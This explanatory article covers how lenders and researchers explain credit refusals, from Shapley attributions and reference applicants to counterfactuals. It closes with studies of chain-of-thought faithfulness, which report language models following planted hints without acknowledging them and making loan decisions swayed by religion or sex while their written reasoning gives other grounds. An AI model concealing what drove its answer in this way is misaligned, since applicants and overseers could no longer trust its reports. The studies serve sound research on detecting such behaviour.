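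Some models that developers promote as readable are also hard to read. An *additive model* gives each feature its own curve and adds the results, and some versions include a surface for each important pair of features. Such a surface could show Pruitt's interaction. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that these surfaces are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what is known about the subject. His alternative restricts each surface to a simple hill-like shape, and on six datasets it came close to the accuracy of the unrestricted versions.

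### Equally accurate models that disagree

Rudin theorizes that accurate, readable models should be common. Limited data are usually not enough to identify a single best model, so many models may perform about equally well. Researchers call this group of models the *Rashomon set*, and the larger it is, the more likely it is to include a simple model.

The same fact makes it harder to say that a decision has a single reason. Suppose Pruitt's lender trains two models with the same AUC, and one puts her risk at 18 percent and the other at 11. Whether she gets the loan then depends on which model the lender deployed. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for this situation, because an applicant could fairly ask why the less favorable model should determine the outcome.

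Two models can also make the same decisions using different variables. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a credit-scoring study in which two models made the same prediction in every case, although one relied on gender and the other on variables such as income and tax history.

"High card balances" may therefore accurately explain what the lender's version 7 did with Pruitt's file, even if an equally good model would give another reason or approve her. She still needs that explanation, because version 7 is the model that counted against her, but it is weaker evidence about why she is a risky borrower. The lender could test how much the decision depends on its choice of model by training a hundred models of similar accuracy and counting how many would refuse her. The choice hardly matters if 97 would, but if only 55 would, the case for sending her file to a person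 is much stronger.

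## How lenders turn a score into stated reasons for refusal

According to Joan Pruitt's notice, the lender refused her because her card balances were too high for her limits. The scoring model returned only an 18 percent risk of default. To turn that number into a reason, a lender can compare her with an applicant it would have approved. It works out how much each difference between the two adds to her risk, combines items that overlap, ranks the results and puts the largest into words. The lender makes a choice at each step, and different choices can produce different reasons for the same score.

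### Dividing the difference between two applicants

*Feature attribution* means dividing a model's output among its input features. On a scorecard, an analyst can do this by subtraction. If a recent missed payment lowers Pruitt's score by 55 points and the approved applicant has no recent missed payments, the missed payment accounts for 55 points of the gap between their scores.

Subtraction doesn't work when features interact. In the earlier boosted-tree example, Pruitt's risk was 18 percent with both problems, 9 with high utilization alone, 10 with a missed payment alone and 6 with neither. Suppose the lender compares her with an applicant who has neither problem. The gap is 12 percentage points, and each problem's share depends on which one the analyst adds first:

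| Order | Points added by high utilization | Points added by missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization first | 3 (from 6 to 9) | 9 (from 9 to 18) |
| Missed payment first | 8 (from 10 to 18) | 4 (from 6 to 10) |
| Average | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The averages in the last row are *Shapley values*. A feature's Shapley value is its contribution to the output, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Lloyd Shapley proposed the calculation in 1953 as a way to divide the gains of a cooperating group among its members. For a model with n features, the value for feature k is

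φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's output for an applicant with Pruitt's values for the features in S and the approved applicant's values for the rest. The second bracket is therefore what feature k adds to the output when the features in S already have Pruitt's values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly those features come before k. With two features, both shares are one half, which gives (3 + 8)/2 for utilization and (9 + 4)/2 for the missed payment.

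Shapley values always add up to the whole gap. Here each problem gets the points it causes alone, 3 or 4, plus half of the 5 points that appear only when both are present. Analysts often do the calculation on the model's total, z, instead of the probability. Utilization then gets 0.56 and the missed payment 0.68, so the order is the same. The formula needs an output for every possible mixture, and the number of mixtures doubles with each added feature, from 1,024 for ten features to about a million for twenty.

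### The choice of reference applicant

The person on the other side of the comparison is the *reference applicant*, who can be real or constructed. Applicants with only one of Pruitt's problems fall below the 12 percent cutoff, so her lender has at least three candidates:

| Reference applicant | Reference applicant's risk | Points for utilization | Points for missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 6% | 5.5 | 6.5 |
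| Same missed payment, low utilization | 10% | 8 | 0 |
| Same high utilization, no missed payment | 9% | 0 | 9 |

The model and Pruitt's file are the same in all three comparisons, but the reasons differ. The missed payment is the leading reason in the first. In the second it is not a reason, and utilization accounts for all 8 points. In the third, the missed payment is the only reason.

Wells Fargo researchers Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) discussed this choice in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, which adapted a method called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, to credit refusals. B-Shap compares the refused applicant with a single reference point, as in the tables above. The more widely used SHAP method starts from the average output over a population and usually takes more computing. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on its procedure.

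Nair and colleagues described several reference points with which a lender could compare a refused applicant. A common practice was to set every feature at or near its best value, but they thought a percentile such as the median was more reasonable. A lender could also use the nearest point at which the applicant would pass. This shows the smallest change that would have been enough, but the point differs from person to person and is uncertain because the lender estimated the model from past data. Their own example used the 75th percentile of each feature, which produced a reference with a default risk of 1.6 percent, far below the cutoff of 25 percent. Comparing an applicant with such a strong reference can identify shortfalls that many approved borrowers share.

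Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo paper, and Burakov measured how much the choice of comparison group affects the main reason given for a refusal. They simulated credit bureau records, trained a boosted-tree model and set the cutoff to refuse the riskiest 20 percent. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals twice, each time comparing the refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. One group of 50 was drawn at random, and the other was the 50 whom the model's trees sorted most like the refused applicant. The main reason differed between the two comparisons for 32 percent of refused applicants.

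One of these applicants had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53 percent of a card limit of about $31,000. People in the random group also used 53 percent of their limits on average, but only 54 percent had any delinquency. Against this group, delinquency contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76 in z, while card use contributed −0.07. One contribution can exceed the gap because others offset it. Everyone in the similar group had a delinquency, and their average card use was 27 percent. Against them, card use contributed 1.14 and delinquency only 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov selected this case because the reversal in the two factors' contributions was unusually large.

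In the random comparison, the age of the applicant's credit file also made the second-largest contribution to the refusal (0.40), even though their oldest account was over 24 years old. This reflected the simulation's artificial rule that a young file lowers the risk of people who use much of their credit. "Length of credit history" would therefore have been an accurate reason, but the applicant could not have made sense of it.

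Errors in the model affected the reasons much less than the choice of reference did. Sudjianto and Burakov had written the formula that generated the defaults, so they could repeat the attribution using the true risks instead of the model's estimates. The leading reason stayed the same for 93 percent of applicants. The 32 percent figure comes from artificial records, so the share at a real lender could be higher or lower.

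### Grouping related fields and choosing the words

Credit models often contain several measures of the same problem. In one refusal that Nair and colleagues worked through, the applicant had an 86 percent risk of default. Two counts of late accounts made up 31 and 17 percent of the gap in z, the amount past due 29 percent, and the age of the credit history 26.5 percent. A notice that listed the top four items would mention late payment three times. When the researchers treated the three measures as one item, it accounted for 76 percent of the gap and credit age for 30 percent. The total is above 100 percent because the applicant's balances counted slightly in their favor.

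Grouping also avoids some impossible applicants. Without it, a mixture could combine Pruitt's $8,100 balance and 81 percent utilization with the reference applicant's $20,000 limit. No applicant could have all three, so the model's output for them means little. Sudjianto and Burakov therefore switch balance, limit and utilization together. A lender has to form the groups before calculating Shapley values, because adding up the separate values afterward does not generally give the same result. Even with grouping, a mixture can combine plausible card figures with an implausible payment history, and the researchers did not check for this.

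The lender still has to turn a group of fields into a stated reason. A large contribution from "revolving credit" could mean that the balance is too high or that the limit is too low. In the reversed case above, the refused applicant owed about twice as much as similar applicants on roughly the same limit, which suggests heavy use. The Shapley value for the group of fields does not distinguish between a high balance and a low limit, so someone has to check the underlying fields before wording the reason.

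Some models make it hard to give sensible reasons for refusal, whichever method the lender uses to find them. If a model's estimate of risk sometimes fell as the number of overdue accounts rose, an applicant could not rely on a notice that cited overdue accounts. Nair and colleagues argue that lenders should constrain models during training to prevent this. In their example, a neural network constrained in this way had an AUC of 0.797 on new data, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained one. They also object to models whose output jumps at a boundary, because two almost identical applicants can then get different decisions. Binned scorecards and boosted trees both have such jumps, although they are smaller in boosted trees, which combine many small trees.

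### A contribution to the score and evidence about default

Sudjianto and Burakov distinguish a feature's contribution to a score from its value as evidence of default. The contribution explains why the applicant's score is worse than those of certain approved people, while the value as evidence is how much the fact changes the applicant's risk once the rest of the file is known. The feature with the largest contribution may therefore not be the strongest sign that the applicant will default.

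Suppose the default rate is 13 percent among borrowers at all levels of card use whose files otherwise resemble Pruitt's, and 18 percent among those who also match her card use. Learning her card use then moves the odds of default from 13:87 to 18:82, a factor of about 1.47. The natural logarithm of this factor, 0.38, is the *conditional weight of evidence*. It is smaller than the 0.68 that utilization contributes to the difference in z between Pruitt and the approved applicant with the same missed payment, because that applicant has low utilization, while the 13 percent average includes other heavy card users.

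When features overlap, a feature's contribution to the score gap can differ greatly from the evidence it adds. Among refused applicants in the simulation, revolving credit contributed 0.42 to the score gap on average, but added only 0.19 in evidence once the other features were known. Late payments and recent credit applications already reflected much of the same financial stress.

Evidence does not depend on the choice of approved applicants. In the reversed case, the evidence was 2.01 for delinquency and 1.05 for revolving credit, so delinquency was the stronger warning sign whichever group the lender used. But Sudjianto and Burakov do not propose putting evidence in the notice, because the notice has to explain the score the lender used. A real lender would also have to estimate the evidence, which works better for some features than others. On a public dataset of home-equity borrowers,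 the estimates from two methods had a correlation of 0.87 for revolving debt and 0.35 for installment debt.

### Measures of faithfulness that disagree

A lender should also check that its stated reasons match the model. Researchers call this match *faithfulness*, and they have proposed many measures of it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders:

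- *Infidelity* treats an attribution as a prediction. A tester changes some features, adds up their attributions and compares the total with the change in the model's output. Infidelity is the average squared error, so lower is better.
- *Sufficiency* asks whether the named features are enough to support the result. The tester keeps those features and resets the others to reference values. The measure is how far the score falls, and lower is better.
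- *Comprehensiveness* asks whether the result depends on the named features. The tester resets them and keeps the others. The measure is again the fall in the score, but this time higher is better.

Suppose Pruitt's notice names only the missed payment, and the reference applicant has neither a missed payment nor high utilization. Keeping Pruitt's missed payment and resetting her utilization to the reference value lowers her risk from 18 to 10 percent, so sufficiency is 8 points. Resetting the missed payment and keeping her utilization lowers her risk from 18 to 9 percent, so comprehensiveness is 9 points. If the notice named only utilization, sufficiency would be 9 points and comprehensiveness 8. The missed payment scores better on both measures, because lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

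With four features, the measures can disagree. Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model that gives a score of 20, along with three attributions for it. Infidelity uses all four attributed values, and the other two measures use only the two highest-ranked features:

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
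|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The two measures rank B and C differently. Keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 7, while keeping only 3 and 4 leaves 6, so B beats C on sufficiency. But removing 2 and 3 leaves a score of 5, while removing 3 and 4 leaves 1, so C beats B on comprehensiveness.

Even a single measure can rank two attributions differently depending on which inputs the tester changes. If a tester resets Pruitt's problems one at a time, her risk falls by 8 points for utilization and 9 for the missed payment. The Shapley values, 5.5 and 6.5, are each 2.5 points too low, which gives an infidelity of 6.25. An attribution of 8 and 9 would have an infidelity of zero, even though it adds up to 17 points and the gap is 12. If the tester also resets both problems together, the Shapley values have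 the lower infidelity, 4.2 against 8.3.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that such disagreements are not measurement errors, because the measures test different claims. A list of features doesn't show which claim the lender is making. For example, "these facts were enough to refuse you" and "without these facts we would have approved you" can require different lists. Whoever evaluates a notice has to decide which claim the lender is making and defend that decision.

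They argue that lenders should compare a refused applicant with a reference close to the standard for approval, because a credit notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them. The official commentary on the United States notice rule accepts comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one method. A close reference also helps applicants see where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published example used a much stronger one.

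That argument is convincing, but it leaves a lot undecided. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, both comparison groups had narrowly passed, yet switching between them changed the leading reason for about a third of applicants. Pruitt's reference applicants at 9 and 10 percent are also both near the cutoff, but comparisons with them lead to opposite reasons.

Shanklin and colleagues also don't settle how a notice should treat interactions. In their example, a short credit history and high utilization together raise z by 4, but neither has an effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. B-Shap splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilization would lower z by 4, more than correcting either named item. If the credit bureau had recorded the utilization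 wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking features by how much correcting each one alone would improve the score does not always work. Suppose a model applies a penalty when either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method would assign zero importance to both problems.

### What would have had to differ

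A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have led to approval. For example, the lender could tell Pruitt that it would have approved her at 45 percent utilization. On limits of $10,000, that means reducing her balances by $3,600. She can understand this without knowing about attribution, and the lender can verify it by running the model once more.

*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) expresses the search as a minimization problem. The software looks for an altered applicant x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

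L(f(x′), approval) + λ × dist(x, x′)

The first term penalizes altered applicants whom the model would not approve. The second is the distance from the real applicant, x, and λ sets how much that distance matters. For the result to serve as advice, the search must change only traits that the applicant can change. A tester would also count how many features changed and check whether the altered applicant resembles anyone in the training data, since the nearest solution may be a combination of features that no real person has.

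A true counterfactual can still be poor advice. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) cites a 2021 argument that counterfactuals show people what they need to reach but not how to reach it. Pruitt applied for the loan to pay off her cards, so advice to pay them down first may not help her much. She could ask an issuer for a higher limit, but the request might add a credit inquiry to her file and raise her score on another feature. She cannot undo the missed payment and can only wait for it to matter less.

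*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again in two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be acceptable, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earning more. With a complex model, either assumption can be false. She can't check them, but the bank can by running the model on other cases.

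Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should attach a card listing the conditions under which it holds. They made one for a small decision tree trained on German loan data, where the advice to an applicant was to open a savings account and build it up to 100 marks. The advice also holds for any higher amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. A new job or another dependent could change the result. With a more complex model, the advice might work only in a tiny range, and the card would then carry a warning not to rely on it. They also prove that a counterfactual with no such range around it, or around the applicant's present situation, gives no reliable information about the model's behavior.

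Doctors can misread SHAP values in similar ways. In another example from Günther and colleagues, a doctor looks at a model that predicts heart disease. Among similar patients, the SHAP value for age rises with age, so the doctor may infer that the model would put a given patient at higher risk if they were older. But for one patient, the predicted risk fell as the researchers raised the age and held everything else fixed. Changing the age can also change the SHAP values of other features, which a plot of the SHAP values for age does not show. The researchers add that an adversary can manipulate SHAP attributions.

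### Language models that put attributions into prose

Few applicants could interpret a contribution of 0.56, so some developers have a language model rewrite attributions as a letter. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested five models at this task on refusals and other unfavorable decisions. Each model received the person's data, typical values among accepted people, and the three features with the largest SHAP values. The researchers then checked whether the text gave the right values, the right direction (for or against the applicant) and the right order of importance. These are the results for 100 refused loans from a German dataset:

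| Language model | Correct values | Correct direction | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Across the study's four datasets, 86 percent of the errors in direction presented a favorable feature as a reason for the unfavorable decision. Many of these errors sounded reasonable. The German credit model counted a "critical" credit history and the lack of a checking account in the applicant's favor, but GPT-4o mini always described such features as problems. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods. An applicant who believed one might try to change something that had helped their application.

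The errors affected women more often than men. GPT-4o mini usually listed the checking account first, regardless of the attribution. The checking account was the leading feature for 57 percent of men but 38 percent of women, so the model identified the leading feature correctly for 90 percent of men and 65 percent of women. Hiding the applicant's sex and age from the language model does not prevent this kind of error, because the error depends on the other data in the file.

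The two most expensive models made far fewer mistakes, and the study found no differences in accuracy between social groups for either. Newer models may do better. However, a bank that does not want to send customer files to an outside company may prefer a small model it can run itself, and the small models in the study did worst.

A lender could test each letter before sending it, using a method like the researchers'. They had another language model extract the values, directions and order from each text, then used software to compare these with the original attributions. When they checked 100 extractions by hand, 94 were entirely correct. This kind of check can catch a letter that misstates the attributions, but not a leading reason that depends on an unsuitable reference applicant.

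## What a language model's written reasoning and internal activity reveal

Suppose Joan Pruitt's lender has a language model read her whole file and recommend a decision. Before answering, the model writes a few paragraphs in which it lists her card balances, divides them by her limits to get 81 percent, mentions the missed payment and concludes that the lender should refuse her. Researchers call intermediate text like this a *chain of thought*. It looks like a plain-English account of the steps between the file and the decision, which a boosted-tree model cannot provide.

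An underwriter can use a language model's written reasoning to check the arithmetic and see whether the model mistook a closed credit card for an open one. But the model generated this text just as it generated the recommendation, and the text may leave out whatever determined the decision. Feature attributions also may not reflect how a model reached its decision, but Shapley values at least add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, while written reasoning has no comparable constraint.

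### Two routes from the file to the decision

Each token that a language model writes can depend on everything before it. When the model writes "refuse", it can draw on both the reasoning it has just written and Pruitt's file, which is still in its input. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes one route from the prompt, P, through the chain of thought, C, to the answer, A, and another directly from P to A. If the file mentions Pruitt's church, that mention can affect the decision by the direct route even if the chain of thought discusses only her debts.

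A model's chain of thought can omit factors that influenced its answer, even if nobody designed the model to hide them. Training often rewards good answers, and a chain of thought can help produce a good answer without describing everything that went into it.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that no one should treat a language model's written reasoning as an explanation without further checks, although many researchers do. The team had a language model sort 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. In about 22 percent of them, a central claim depended on the written reasoning reflecting how the model worked. The share was 14 of 35 among medical papers and 3 of 13 among law and finance papers, both small samples.

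### Four tests of a faithful account

Barez and colleagues ask that a chain of thought identify the factors that mattered and correctly describe how those factors led to the answer. They don't expect it to list every calculation inside the network. They divide this requirement into four tests.

*Causal relevance* is whether an individual step in the written reasoning affects the model's decision. Suppose a step says that Pruitt missed a payment in May. A tester changes it to say that she has never missed a payment and lets the model continue from there. If the model still refuses her, and would do so whatever the step said, the step was irrelevant.

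*Causal dependence* means that the model's conclusion depends on its written reasoning. Suppose a loan officer leaves a note in the file saying he expects a refusal. The model writes a paragraph about debt and refuses the loan. Without the note, it writes nearly the same paragraph but approves the loan. The refusal therefore depended on the note, not on the reasoning about debt.

*Completeness* requires the written reasoning to disclose every critical factor. A hospital's model might diagnose pneumonia and cite the patient's fever and cough. Even if both affected the diagnosis, the account would be incomplete if the model also relied on the name of the ward.

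*Soundness* means that the reasoning is correct by the standards of the field. Suppose a model writes that monthly debts of $1,900 divided by an income of $5,000 is 48 percent, then two lines later uses the correct figure of 38 percent without comment. Following the written steps would lead to a different answer from the model's, so the model did some of the work outside the written text.

Soundness does not fit well with the other three tests, because a faithful account of bad reasoning would be unsound. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not a strict requirement, yet they also call the four tests jointly necessary. A lender would probably do best to treat soundness as a separate question. An unsound but faithful account would be very useful to Pruitt, because it would show her what to dispute.

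Some failures are easier to detect than others. A careful reader can spot the switch from 48 to 38 percent. A tester has to run the file again without the loan officer's note to discover the note's effect. But if the model reached its answer by a shortcut and wrote a coherent, correct derivation of the same answer, Barez and colleagues think only examining the model's internals would reveal the shortcut.

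### Planting a hint

The most common experiment adds a hint to a question and checks whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran it on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all suggesting the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model changed its answer to the suggested one. The five kinds that were written statements changed the answer 10,276 times. The sixth only reordered the options and rarely had any effect.

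Young then used two methods to check whether the text acknowledged the hint. In the first, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second started with a keyword search, which counted any characteristic mention of the hint as an acknowledgment, and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
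|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The disagreement over the professor shows a weakness of keyword searches. A chain of thought can pass one by mentioning the professor's opinion, even if it then derives the answer as if independently. A lender that searches its own records for words like "religion" would face the same problem, because a mention does not show what the model did with the information.

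The Claude judge's faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, compared with 39 percent in an earlier experiment by Yanda Chen and others. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgment. A model's faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows which hints and judge were used.

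Young also compared the long reasoning text with the short final answer that a user sees. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 percent of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as the models suppressing what they had recognized. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most things. Either way, a bank that sees only the final answer would miss many influences that appear in the reasoning text.

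Zaman and Srivastava, cited by Barez and colleagues, warn that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Results can also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young describes a test of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent of the time.

Results on medical questions are similar. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. When the prompt ended with a hint naming a wrong option, the models switched to that option in 72 to 82 percent of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it about half the time but followed it about as often as the others. An earlier doctor's mistaken diagnosis in a real patient's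 file could have much the same effect as the hint.

### Removing steps and evidence

A different approach is to alter the reasoning. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. These changes affected the answers much more on some tasks than on others.

Afolabi and colleagues' best-known result comes from a related experiment. They asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. Then they blacked out one quotation at a time in the question and ran the model again. Only about 10 percent of the removals changed the answer. The team removed the evidence that a step cited and let the model write new reasoning, rather than deleting the step and keeping the rest. The result therefore does not show that nine in ten steps had no effect on the answer, though reports of it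 can give that impression.

One example question from Afolabi and colleagues describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells. These signs point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. If a tester blacks out the silver hair, a good doctor may still reach the same diagnosis from the other signs, even though the hair was a real reason for it. The experiment measures how often one piece of evidence was necessary. Afolabi and colleagues call this measure a lower bound on causal influence, because it cannot detect steps that matter only in combination.

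They also report that removing evidence corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it made correct ones wrong, and they take this as a likely sign of unfaithfulness. The support for this is thin, because only ChatGPT's result was statistically distinguishable from zero, and its correction rate is based on the eight questions out of 100 that it had originally answered wrong. The models also ran at default settings, which can give different answers to the same question, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

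Little other medical evidence is available to compare this with. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed tests of clinical reasoning and found only one clinical study that removed material to see what caused the answer. That study used multiple-choice questions. They found none that did this for free-text reasoning over a patient's accumulated records, which is the more likely use in a hospital.

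Jia and colleagues try to measure faithfulness without designing a new hint or deletion for every task. They define three properties of a chain of thought:

- *Sufficiency* means that the text determines the answer. The measure is H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains for a second model that sees only the text. If that model puts the chance of refusal at 97 percent, the uncertainty is 0.19 bits. At 50 percent it is one bit, and the text was no help.
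- *Completeness* means that the prompt adds nothing about the answer once the text is known. In symbols, I(P; A | C) is close to zero. A tester can block the answer's access to the prompt and compare the model's probabilities. If the chance of refusal falls from 90 to 60 percent, the difference between the two distributions is 0.33 bits, and something in the file was affecting the decision directly.
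- *Necessity* means that the answer depends causally on the text. A tester has to change or block the text to find out, because a thorough rationalization and real reasoning can read exactly the same.

They also measured how much tiny changes in the model's internal representation of each token affected the answer. If most of the effect comes from tokens in the prompt, the direct route is probably dominant.

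The researchers checked these measures on cases where a hint had changed the answers of two models. Other language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 percent. The sufficiency and sensitivity measures ranked the two models the same way, but the necessity measure that blocks the text ranked them in the opposite order. A plausible definition therefore doesn't guarantee that a measure is reliable, and anyone who uses such a measure should first check it against cases with a known answer.

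### Loan decisions that turned on an unmentioned trait

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on loan, hiring and university admission decisions. The researchers had a language model read 30 sample applications and propose traits that might affect the decisions, rather than choosing the traits themselves. Another model then wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ in only one trait, and the tested model decided on both.

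The team reported a trait as an unmentioned bias if it passed two tests. Among the pairs where the decisions differed, one version had to win significantly more often than the other. The reasoning also had to cite the trait as a factor in no more than 30 percent of those pairs. These are the results for 2,500 artificial loan applications:

| Version approved more often | Models affected | Difference in approval rate |
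|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Applicant proficient in English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Formally written application | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Ethnic minority applicant | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 points |

An applicant's religion affected Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. In one pair of applications, the finances were identical and only a single sentence about the applicant's religion differed. The reasoning for the refusal described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the reasoning for the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by good credit. Neither cited religion. Across all the pairs where religion changed the decision, only 12.4 percent of the responses cited it.

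An underwriter who read only one of the two texts would find nothing wrong with it, because each gives a true figure and a defensible judgment about that figure. Someone would have to compare the texts to see the problem, and a lender normally has just one.

In hiring, the team found unmentioned preferences for women in five models and for applicants with names associated with Black Americans in five. Agarwal and colleagues found bias in the opposite direction in their mortgage test, where three models refused applicants from minority neighborhoods more often. The two tests used different models, and the mortgage test changed the applicant's neighborhood while the hiring test changed the applicant's own traits. A tester should therefore look for effects in both directions.

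Some models disclose more in their reasoning than others. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background, and in loan decisions it sometimes dismissed that background as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count this as mentioning the trait, so their results exclude many possible effects in Grok. But reasoning that wrongly dismisses a trait could mislead a reader more than reasoning that omits it.

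The applications were artificial, and the automatic edits sometimes changed more than the intended trait. A filter removed 42 percent of the candidate traits for this reason, but some flawed ones may have passed. The team also warns that an unmentioned factor is not necessarily improper. The statistical thresholds were strict, so smaller effects probably went undetected. When the team secretly instructed a model to favor or penalize certain traits, the method caught 85 percent of the planted biases.

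### When the text does carry the decision

A chain of thought is more trustworthy when the model could not have reached the answer without it. A network can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next token. If Pruitt had twelve debts with different interest rates, the model might have to write down each monthly payment before it could add them up. Changing one of those payments in the text would then probably change the total. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work by Emmons and others that defends monitoring the chain of thought on difficult tasks for this reason, but they add that even a necessary chain of thought can omit factors that affected the answer.

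In lending, a model may need to write out steps to add up an applicant's payments, but it can judge whether 38 percent of income is too much without writing anything down. A trait such as religion could influence that judgment.

In one medical study, the text a model had written before giving an answer often predicted that answer. *MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 cases in which a model for maternal and child health failed to give a usable answer at its first attempt, usually because it ran out of space. A set of fixed rules found a stated diagnosis in 75 of the unfinished texts. When the model continued, it gave the same diagnosis in 67 of those 75. However, the researchers did not alter the text, so the patient's description could have produced both the text and the answer.

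Developers can also train models to write more faithful reasoning. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded a chain of thought if it helped a second model predict what the first would have answered to a different input. In Pruitt's case, the second model would read the reasoning and predict what the first would have decided without the loan officer's note. If the note had changed the decision, the second model would predict correctly only if the first had written that it did. Reasoning that wrongly attributed the decision to the note would also lead to a wrong prediction. When reasoning misled the second model, the researchers had the first model rewrite it, then trained on the corrected version.

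This made the second model 35 points more accurate at detecting the influence of planted cues, but only 2 points more accurate on more varied changes to the question. The improvement also did not carry over to cues that argue against an answer. A model trained on notes that recommend an answer might therefore still omit the effect of a note that warns against one. The method aims only to make the influence of cues visible, not to stop the model from following them.

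Jia and colleagues changed the training process instead of the reward, so that the model learned mainly through its written reasoning. They trained one model on math problems without hints and later gave it incorrect hints. It followed them about as often as a conventionally trained model did. By a loose measure, its text reflected the hint about 90 percent of the time when it followed one, while the conventional model's disclosures declined during training. These were small models solving math and coding problems, and nobody has shown the same improvement in loan decisions.

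A lender cannot substitute accuracy for such tests. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compared the steps that logically support each part of a chain of thought with the steps the model statistically relied on. Where these differed, the model tended to be less certain of its answer but was not consistently more likely to be wrong. A model could therefore make accurate loan decisions and still explain them unreliably.

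### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model's written reasoning may omit factors that affected its decision. Researchers can instead use several methods to read the network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers that its layers produce.

A *probe* is a small model that predicts one fact from another model's activations. To test whether a lending model's activations contain information about an applicant's religion, a bank could collect files with and without a mention of religion, record the activations at one layer, and fit a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also works on new files, the information is present in that layer, but this does not prove that the model uses it. Researchers have also used probes to detect that a model has settled on an answer before its written reasoning ends, according to *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*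 (2026).

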